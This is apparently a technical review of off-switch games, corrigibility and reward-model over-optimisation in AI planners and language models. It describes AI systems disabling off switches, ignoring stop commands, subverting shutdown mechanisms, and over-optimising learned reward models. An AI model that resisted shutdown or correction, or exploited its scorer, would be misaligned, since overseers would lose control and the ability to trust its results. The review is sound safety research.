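The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety specification before dividing up the work. The specification seems to have helped in a different way from the safety lead, by making the coders more cautious within their own modules without leading them to test the whole program more often. Using both the safety lead and the specification was the most reliable fix. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

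The evidence for the mechanism is only suggestive. Another language model labelled the behaviours in the transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels despite instructions to rely only on quotations. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for just one of the five models. Every team consisted of copies of a single Anthropic model, so the study did not test whether differently trained models would be better at catching each other's mistakes.

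## Why a preference learner defers to people, and what this depends on

Some preference learners have a reason to leave their own off switch alone. This is an example of deference, which means letting a person correct, stop or switch off an agent that could act on its own judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this reason exists in a small game between a robot and a person. The proof is short, so it is fairly easy to see how an added planner or filter could invalidate it.

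### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, which would be worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot can:

- act straight away, bypassing the person (for instance by disabling the off switch), which yields $U$;
- switch itself off, which yields 0; or
- propose the action and wait, in which case the person either allows it, yielding $U$, or switches the robot off, yielding 0.

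An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine share one goal and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the goal at the start.

Suppose the person allows every good action and stops every bad one. Let $G$ be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, and $L$ the expected loss from the cases where it is bad, each weighted by its probability. Acting straight away is worth $G - L$, because the robot gets both. Waiting is worth $G$, because the person removes the bad cases. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is therefore

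$$\Delta = G - \max(G - L,\, 0) = \min(L,\, G).$$

Neither $L$ nor $G$ can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here, the person's answer is free information about whether $U$ is above or below zero.

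The theorem depends on three assumptions about the world. The robot's distribution must be accurate, or at least assign some probability to the action being harmful. The person must answer well enough, and the robot must have no easier way to get the same information.

### An example in numbers

The figures in this example are made up. The mug robot finds papers spread over the spot where the mug should go, and it could stack them to one side. There is a 0.7 probability that the owner wants a tidy table, in which case stacking the papers is worth +4. There is a 0.3 probability that the owner laid them out in a particular order, in which case stacking them is worth −6.

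Suppose an action has a 0.7 chance of being worth 4 to the owner and a 0.3 chance of being worth −6. Acting without asking is then worth $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 6 = 1.0$ on average. If the robot asks first, the owner stops it in the bad case, so asking is worth $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$. Asking is still better if interrupting the owner lowers that value by 0.1, to 2.7.

Now suppose the preference learner passes only the expected value, 1.0, to a separate planner. In the planner's calculation, the action is worth exactly 1.0 and a rational owner would say yes, so asking appears to be worth $1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The planner stacks the papers without asking, and three times in ten it ruins the owner's arrangement.

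The learner computed the right average and the planner chose the best option given its input, so neither part is faulty. A textbook result even supports this interface. An agent in a Markov decision process behaves exactly the same if the designer replaces a distribution over reward functions with its average. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the result assumes that the agent cannot learn anything more about the reward. That assumption fails when an owner can say no, because the agent can learn about the reward from the owner's response.

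Without the 0.1 cost, the planner would be indifferent between asking and acting. Any chance of a mistaken answer also breaks the tie. If the planner's model includes a one-in-ten chance that the owner wrongly presses stop, the planner values leaving the switch in the owner's hands at only 0.9, so it has a small incentive to disable the switch. Clark (2026) generalizes this argument in *The Veto Variable*. If an agent treats its goal as settled, a person's power to override it can only lower the expected result, whatever the goal is.

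Passing the full distribution to the planner isn't always enough either, because the planner also needs a suitable model of the owner. Suppose the planner treats a stop as a random event, like a power cut, that happens 30 per cent of the time regardless of what the owner wants. Waiting then seems worth $0.7 \times 1.0 = 0.7$, which is less than acting. Waiting is only valuable if stops are more likely when the action is bad.

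Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, obtained similar results for a robot that learns from comparisons. They proved that if the robot has no uncertainty about the person's preferences, deferring is never optimal when the person sometimes errs or communication carries a penalty. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that used a point estimate never deferred, as the proof implies. They also tested three ways of computing the posterior, two of them fairly rough approximations, and found only small differences in the resulting decisions. This suggests that a planner may not need a very exact posterior to keep the incentive to ask, which is mildly encouraging for interface designers.

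### People who make mistakes

Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever case holds. The robot then gets the +4 less often and sometimes gets the −6, so asking is worth

$$0.7(1-e) \times 4 - 0.3e \times 6 = 2.8 - 4.6e.$$

This falls to 1.0, the value of acting, at $e \approx 0.39$. With the 0.1 cost of asking, the limit is about 0.37.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, generalised this calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed a bell-curve belief and a particular formula for human error. Wängberg and colleagues instead allow any belief, and represent a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $g$ its average value if it is good, and $\ell$ its average value (a negative number) if it is bad. Let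 $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the probabilities that the person answers correctly in the good and bad cases. Then waiting is worth

$$p\,r^+ g + (1-p)(1-r^-)\,\ell.$$

(The theorem as printed has $r^-$ where $1 - r^-$ should be, but the proof has the right expression.)

Leaving aside the cost of asking, the robot's incentive to bypass its owner comes from the owner refusing good actions, not from the owner allowing harmful ones. In the papers example, if the owner never allows a harmful action but sometimes refuses a good one, asking beats acting until the owner refuses about 64 per cent of good actions. If the owner never refuses a good action but sometimes allows a harmful one, asking beats acting at any error rate below 100 per cent. An owner who agrees to everything still gives the robot no reason to avoid asking, but asking no longer protects anyone.

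Benavoli and colleagues object that real people who make mistakes are not trying to minimise their own utility. I think this matters little for a single yes-or-no answer, because the calculation uses only the chance that the answer is wrong.

Another weakness of the formula is its assumption that the owner makes mistakes at least as often when more is at stake. If the owner errs mostly on trivial questions, the formula underestimates the value of asking.

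Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model exactly that pattern. Their person allows an action with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out where deference ends for such a person. If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

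$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

As the robot learns more, it tolerates fewer human mistakes. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, it waits as long as $\beta$ is at most 2. A person with $\beta = 2$ allows an action worth +2 only 73 per cent of the time. If further learning halves the standard deviation and leaves the mean unchanged, $\beta$ can be at most 0.5, and a person with $\beta = 0.5$ allows the same action 98 per cent of the time.

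Once the robot has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It may be harmless if the robot has learned the person's preferences correctly, but a robot with a wrong prior or reward function can become just as certain. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives examples in which such a robot ignores stop commands.

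A designer could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. More deference also isn't always better. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

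### Costs, repeated decisions and other sources of information

Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax other assumptions of the game in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, including the assumption that asking questions has no downside. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would do little harm, but would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. A robot that subtracts a penalty for each question asks only when $\Delta$ exceeds the penalty. If the chance that the owner wants the papers left alone were 1 per cent, acting would be worth 3.90 and asking 3.86, so the robot would act.

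Freedman and Gleave think this behaviour may be better than strict deference, provided the robot's uncertainty is accurate. If the robot puts the chance at 1 per cent when it is really 30 per cent, the owner gets the same result as from the planner that received only the average.

Another assumption is that the game ends after one decision. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot can infer that the first action was bad, but the second might be good, so it does better by staying on and proposing the second. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A command to shut down then implies that no other action is worth trying.

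Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name another limitation, that the robot learns about $U$ only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

A preference learner in a hybrid is more likely to stop asking people what they want, because the added part may give it another source of that information. Suppose a designer gives the mug robot a language model that predicts the owner's answers and can be consulted without penalty. If the predictor errs with probability $e$, consulting it is worth $2.8 - 4.6e$, while asking the owner is worth 2.7. The robot therefore stops asking once it estimates that the predictor's error rate is below about 2 per cent. Its safety then depends on that estimate being right and on the predictor staying accurate in unfamiliar situations.

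### When the robot knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant helps a person delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

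| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives an average payoff of 1. Even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, the pair does best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average payoff to 7/4.

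Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. With full communication, the file example becomes the first case. The assistant could report the type of code, and the person could then decide correctly in all four situations, for an average payoff of 2, so the assistant could always ask.

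But partly improving the person's information or the assistant's ability to communicate can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. Showing the person the full number raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant can achieve this only by running one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

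Garber and colleagues prove that such situations exist but leave open how often they arise in practice. In each one, bypassing the person raises the payoff, so it is a problem only if the payoff omits something the person cares about, which seems likely when the payoff is learned. A planner that has compared thousands of routes will also tend to have information about them that the owner lacks, so a hybrid needs a good interface with its owner as well as between its parts.

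### Two agents that each defer

Deference can also fail when a system contains several agents that would each defer alone. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, under one manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint value is 40 per cent of the first campaign's value plus 60 per cent of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48.

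Each agent prefers asking to launching, by 0.49 to 0.48, when the other is switched off. When both are active, the only stable outcome in which neither randomises is that both launch without asking. Each agent expects the other campaign to lose money, and asking would let the manager run only that one.

This example is delicate because its margin is only 0.01, but Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for many other ways of combining values. They also prove that if the value of actions taken together is just the sum of their separate values, any number of agents that defer individually also defer as a group. Adding even a fixed bonus for acting together can stop the group from deferring.

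### Reward models that pass on one score

Reward models for language models usually have no such theorem. They give a single score without its uncertainty, so training a language model on their scores resembles planning with only the number 1.0. *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that rewarding highly rated single replies also discourages a model from asking clarifying questions.

A language model may still ask questions or accept shutdown because raters liked that behaviour, but the off-switch theorem gives no reason to expect that it will. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

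Some researchers train several reward models and combine their scores pessimistically, for example by taking the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. The formula still outputs a single number. In the papers example the variance is 21, so subtracting a tenth of it from the average gives −1.1. A planner using that score would leave the papers alone, which is safer than stacking them, but it wouldn't ask.

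An agent that relies on a single score $r$ for an action, however that score is chosen, has nothing to gain by asking its owner. Asking a rational owner appears to be worth $\max(r, 0)$ minus any loss from asking, which can't exceed the better of acting (worth $r$) and doing nothing (worth 0). A more pessimistic score can make the agent stop instead of act, but it can't give the agent a reason to ask.

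Some reward models produce estimates of their own uncertainty, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods for building them. It deliberately tests these models outside any training loop, so its results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates would change what a trained model does.

### What an added component must preserve

For the argument for deference to apply to a hybrid, every added planner, filter, rule or predictor has to preserve the following:

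1. The probability and size of possible harm. Whatever part chooses between acting and asking needs both, and an average or a pessimistic score is not enough.
2. The accuracy of the uncertainty, including some probability that the learner's model of the person is wrong.
3. The connection between stops and reasons. The part that plans has to treat a stop as evidence that the action is bad.
4. The person's ability to judge proposals, which may mean keeping them short and simple. Unnecessary stops weaken the incentive to ask the most.
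5. A cost of asking that is lower than the expected benefit.
6. The person's place as the best source of information about what they want. A predictor of the person's answers can displace the person.
7. The person's access to relevant facts that the system knows.
8. The force of the answer. If the person says no, no other part may carry out the action anyway, and in repeated tasks the person needs separate ways to reject a proposal and to shut the system down.
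9. Deference by the group, if several parts can act. Checking each part with the others switched off is not enough unless the values of their actions simply add up.

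## Search and planning against a learned reward model

A planner that receives only one score per plan has no reason to ask its owner anything. It may also choose worse plans than a robot with no planner, because a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons overrates some options, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. Over-optimisation means searching so hard for a high learned score that the true value of the result falls.

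Designers usually test a reward model on human-labelled comparisons held out from training. High accuracy on this test is a component guarantee for options similar to the ones people compared. A planner can propose options unlike any of those, so the hybrid may not inherit the guarantee.

### How a sampling planner works

Some robots plan by generating many random plans and comparing them. One such method, Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), repeats four steps:

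1. Take a default plan for the next twenty or so movements, and generate a few hundred variations by adding random noise.
2. Simulate each variation and add up the learned rewards along it to get its score.
3. Give each variation a weight that rises with its score, and compute the weighted average of all the plans.
4. Carry out the first movement of the average plan, then start again from the new position.

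In the standard version, a plan with score $\hat{J}$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\hat{J}/\lambda}$. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how strongly the planner favors high-scoring plans. If one plan scores 1 point more than another, its weight is 1.4 times as large at $\lambda = 3$ and about $10^{43}$ times as large at $\lambda = 0.01$. At the lower temperature, the planner in effect carries out only the top-scoring plan. Generating more plans also pushes the planner toward higher scores, because the highest of 1,000 scores is usually higher than the highest of 10.

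Averaging good plans can produce a bad one. If one good route passes to the left of the laptop and another to the right, their average goes over the keyboard. This risk disappears at low temperatures, when a single plan has nearly all the weight.

### Why a harder search finds more mistakes

Suppose each route's score is its true value plus an error, and the two vary independently along bell curves with the same spread. Routes with very high scores then tend to have both high true values and large positive errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of a high score that is real, on average:

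$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

Here the share is one half, so a route that scores 4 points above average is actually about 2 points better. Searching harder still helps, but by less than the gain in score.

The true value falls only if something else goes wrong, usually that the reward model's errors get worse for extreme options. Suppose the owner preferred the route further from the laptop in every comparison. The reward model may then give its highest score to a route that holds the mug out past the edge of the table. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem with the length of answers. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. They had seen optimised language models give very long answers where people would have preferred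 short ones.

### Measured curves for language models

Researchers had often noticed over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. Using human judges would have required a huge number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a language model's answers against them. They then scored the results with the gold model and treated its scores as the true values.

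The simplest way to optimise is best-of-N selection, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves from the model's ordinary answers, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-N it equals $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for $N = 16$, 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $N = 60{,}000$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true value follows

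$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the best results came at $N = 16$, the whole gain would be gone by about $N = 4{,}200$, and any larger search would give worse answers than no search. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

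Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to get high scores, produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. Penalising the language model for moving too far from where it started, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings. Because the gold model defines the true value, these experiments leave out the error that arises because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right.

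Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the safe amount of search depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The designer should therefore let $K$ grow in line with $\log M$, since a smaller $K$ leaves improvements unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Under this formula, the amount of search the designer can use grows very slowly with the number of labels. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41 per cent.

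Aouad and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the true values of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. They also tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best achievable gain. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the test barely distinguishes the two. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3 per cent.

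### The best choice of N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how badly best-of-N can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the language model's ordinary answers, with rewards running from 0 to 1. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, best-of-N falls short of a good policy by at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

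$C$ measures how rarely the language model produces good answers. If one answer in twenty is correct and the good policy gives only correct ones, $C$ is 20. As $N$ grows, the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates, which increases the second. With $C = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the terms are 0.2 and 0.1 at $N = 100$. At $N = 10{,}000$ they are 0.002 and 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

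A reward model can have a small average error and still fail this badly. Suppose the language model gives a particular terrible answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model overrates it by a full point. If all its other scores are right, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01. But best-of-10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of generating that answer at least once, and may then select it. Huang and colleagues prove that the growth with $\sqrt{N}$ is unavoidable in the worst case. The best $N$ can differ between questions and depends on quantities the designer may not know.

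Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a threshold and picks at random among the answers that score above it, rather than always taking the top one. Each answer's probability is proportional to how far it scores above the threshold. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so generating more answers doesn't make the choice more extreme. Huang and colleagues prove that performance never drops below a fixed level, however large $N$ gets.

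They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 answers per problem. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N was 5.6 per cent less accurate than a single answer, while the cautious method was 0.9 per cent more accurate. With the two strongest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12 to 13 per cent.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative (Block also co-wrote the InferenceTimePessimism paper). In their test on GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent by $N = 512$. Their method subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers, and treat an answer as unusual when the prediction error is large. With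 the penalty, accuracy was 81.1 per cent at $N = 512$.

The penalty worked less well on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks unlike the small network's training problems. Plain best-of-N fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent, and the penalised version fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer gave 22.1 per cent, so the reward model did more harm than good on these tasks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a procedure called HedgeTune to look for the amount of search at which performance peaks.

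### Over-optimisation in a robot planner

A robot planner searches again at every step, usually against a reward model trained on far fewer labels than a language-model developer has. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured how this affects the true objective. The planner was MPPI, with 256 plans of 20 steps each. The default plan came from a cloned policy, which is trained to imitate example behaviour and could also control the robot without the planner. The learned scorer was a small neural network fitted to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model.

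All the tasks ran in simulation, where the true reward is known. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged body has to run forwards, and in Hopper, a one-legged body has to hop forwards. For these two tasks, Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers, which agreed with the true ranking on 73 per cent of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64 per cent for Hopper. In the other main tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. Most labels for the arm came from a program that imitates a slightly unreliable person. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs of clips themselves, without knowing which clip had the higher true reward.

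The table gives the average true return, meaning the total true reward over an episode. Gentle search uses $\lambda = 3$ and hard search uses $\lambda = 0.01$.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
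| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate slide, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

In every row, hard search with the learned scorer did worse than using no planner. The most extreme case was the drawer with human labels, which the cloned policy opened in 10 of 10 runs and hard search in 0 of 20. In a recorded episode, the arm made its pulling movement in front of the handle without touching it. With synthetic labels, the arm lifted its hand into a part of the workspace absent from the training data and stayed there.

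Hopper is different because hard search lowered return even with the true reward, so a better reward model wouldn't fix the problem. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, and a plan that does well over those steps can leave the hopper about to fall over.

Search with a learned scorer can also succeed. On the window task, hard search raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels. On the drawer task, 2,000 synthetic labels were enough for hard search to beat the cloned policy, with a return of 948, but on the plate task hard search reached only 319 with the same number of labels.

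### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The scorer trained on human drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.97, the highest of any scorer in the experiments. This measures how well it ranks pairs of clips like those in the training data. The planner uses it to rank 256 slightly different versions of the same plan, which requires much finer distinctions.

Bakshi and Bose measured this second ability directly, as the correlation between learned and true scores across the planner's proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 but a correlation of only 0.07 on the proposals. The hopper scorer's step-by-step correlation with the true reward was just 0.08 on the labelled data, but its correlation on the proposals was 0.66. In eleven of thirteen settings, the correlation on the proposals predicted the initial effect of searching to within 6 per cent.

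The human labels seem to have failed because the labeller found 55 of the 300 pairs too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 labels with the true ranking, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Removing 55 random pairs gave the same result. But when they removed the 55 close pairs and put the rest in the true order, the drawer never opened. "Can't tell" is an honest answer about two similar clips, but it doesn't show which is better, and the planner has to choose between similar plans.

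Noise also makes it harder for the scorers to improve on the cloned policy. That policy was already close to the best possible on the drawer and plate tasks, so adding random noise to its plan usually made the plan worse. On most tasks the noise lowered true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and the scorers' selections recovered only part of that loss. On the window task the noise lowered it by only 0.33 and selection recovered 0.7 to 1.0, so search did better than the cloned policy alone.

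### How much search a scorer can support

Bakshi and Bose also prove a bound on the harm a search can do. Let $w_i$ be the weight the planner gives plan $i$, as a multiple of an equal share. The distance moved is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - 1)^2}.$$

It is zero if all plans count equally, and about 16 if the planner picks one plan out of 256. Let $\sigma$ be the error spread, the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't matter, since it changes no choices. Then

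$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{estimated gain} - \sigma s,$$

where both gains are relative to weighting all plans equally. The proof takes one step. The estimated gain exceeds the true gain by the average of $(w_i - 1)$ times plan $i$'s error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most $\sigma s$, and it reaches $\sigma s$ when the scorer overrates each plan in exact proportion to its extra weight.

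Suppose there are 256 proposals, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top one will be roughly $\sqrt{2\ln 256} \approx 3.33$ above average (a slightly generous approximation). Picking that plan guarantees only

$$3.33 - 0.8 \times 15.97 \approx -9.4.$$

A gentle reweighting gives each plan extra weight in proportion to how far its score is above average. It can move a distance of 0.3, with an estimated gain of 0.3, so its guaranteed gain is $0.3 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = +0.06$.

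The planner can do better than that by searching slightly harder. Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from weights proportional to how far each score exceeds a threshold, with zero weight below it. InferenceTimePessimism uses the same shape. The planner should lower the temperature until

$$\lambda s = \sigma,$$

and then stop. It can check this from its own weights, provided it has an estimate of $\sigma$. In the example, the rule stops at a distance of about 0.94, ignores roughly the worst quarter of the plans, and guarantees a gain of about 0.14. If the error spread is as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee any gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally.

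The −9.4 figure is a very pessimistic worst case because it assumes that nearly all the scorer's error falls on the one plan the planner picks. If the errors instead followed a bell curve and were independent of the plans' true values, the top-scoring plan's true value would be about 1.2 above average, and hard search would beat the gentle reweighting.

Real scorers seem to fall between these cases. Bakshi and Bose compared both approaches at 2,042 points along the cloned policy's runs. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst point it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. The cautious rule, given the true error spread, never lost and gained between 0.05 and 0.53 on average. The worst case matters more here than for a single decision, because an arm that replans 150 times per episode has many chances to meet a bad point.

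The bound covers each choice of weights but not all of its later consequences. For example, it doesn't account for a 20-step plan that causes a fall at step 30, as with the hopper. It also applies to the average value of the weighted plans, while MPPI carries out the average of those plans, which may be worse. The difference between these two values was small in the experiments, at most 0.15 standard deviations.

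### Estimating the error and other fixes

The error spread of a deployed robot's scorer is unknown. A natural way to estimate it is to train five scorers and measure how much they disagree, but this estimate was too low by a factor of up to 2.8. The five had been trained on the same labels, so they shared many mistakes.

Bakshi and Bose therefore calibrate the rule on the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks 100 pairs of proposals, and the designer calculates the share $c$ on which the scorer agrees. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between scorer and ranker is $\hat\rho = \sin(\pi(c - \tfrac12))$, and the estimated error spread is $\sqrt{1 - \hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the scores. Agreement on 70 of the 100 pairs gives an error spread of 0.81, nearly the same as in the example above. If the scorer and ranker agree on 50 pairs or fewer, the rule turns the search off.

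The table compares this with other fixes and gives the number of successful runs in brackets. The cautious ensemble rates each plan by the average score from five scorers minus one standard deviation.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate slide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
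| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Cautious ensemble, hard search | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The cautious ensemble worked well on the drawer task with synthetic labels and almost nowhere else. Bakshi and Bose think this is because the planner can go wrong in two ways. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, it found unfamiliar states that the scorers overrated but disagreed about, so the penalty caught them. On the plate task and with human labels, it seems to have kept choosing plans that looked good briefly but didn't hold up when it replanned. The scorers agreed about those plans, so the penalty had no effect.

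The calibrated rule was the only fix that succeeded in every run on the arm. But it did worse than the cloned policy alone on all three arm columns, so a designer who wanted only to avoid failures could have left out the planner. With the human-label scorer, every calibration turned the search off, which in effect removed the planner. The rule was also too cautious on the window task, where searching would have helped.

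These calibrations ranked the pairs by true return, which a real designer couldn't do. When one author ranked them instead, for a scorer trained on that author's own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, there was almost no search and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. A person who shares the scorer's mistakes can't detect them, so someone other than the original labeller should do the calibration. Both people also called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, which left only the easier pairs and made the scorer's agreement look too high. Correcting for the ties brought the first author's calibration back up to 10 successes in 10 runs.

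Collecting labels from the planner's own episodes helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, ran the planner with it, and then labelled 250 pairs from the resulting episodes. With these labels, hard search reached a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labelled pairs were ordinary, but it still failed in 2 of 10 runs. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975 with no failures, which beat the cloned policy. They tried this only on the drawer. It also requires letting the robot act on a bad scorer for a while, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator.

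A stronger planner made the results worse. Bakshi and Bose tried one that refines its proposals over several rounds and favours plans the scorers disagree about. It was the best planner when it had the true reward, but with the learned scorer its return on the plate task was 68, with no successes.

### Learned dynamics

In these experiments, the planner simulated its plans with the same physics that governed the test. A real robot has to predict the results of its actions with an imperfect world model, so the search can exploit errors in that model as well as in the reward model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors nearly always exist. A world model ranks some policy above one that is really better, unless it ranks all policies in their true order or values them all equally.

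Planning fewer steps ahead limits the effect of model errors. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$. For planning horizons shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ steps, the total reward the model predicts for any policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that allows about ten steps. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same $\varepsilon$ would require $\delta$ to be a hundred times smaller.

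Bakshi and Bose repeated two of their tasks with a dynamics model trained on recorded data. With the true reward, hard search still beat the cloned policy, scoring 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. With the learned scorer, going from gentle to hard search lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. The learned dynamics reduced the best return that search could reach, but the scorer still accounted for the losses under harder search.

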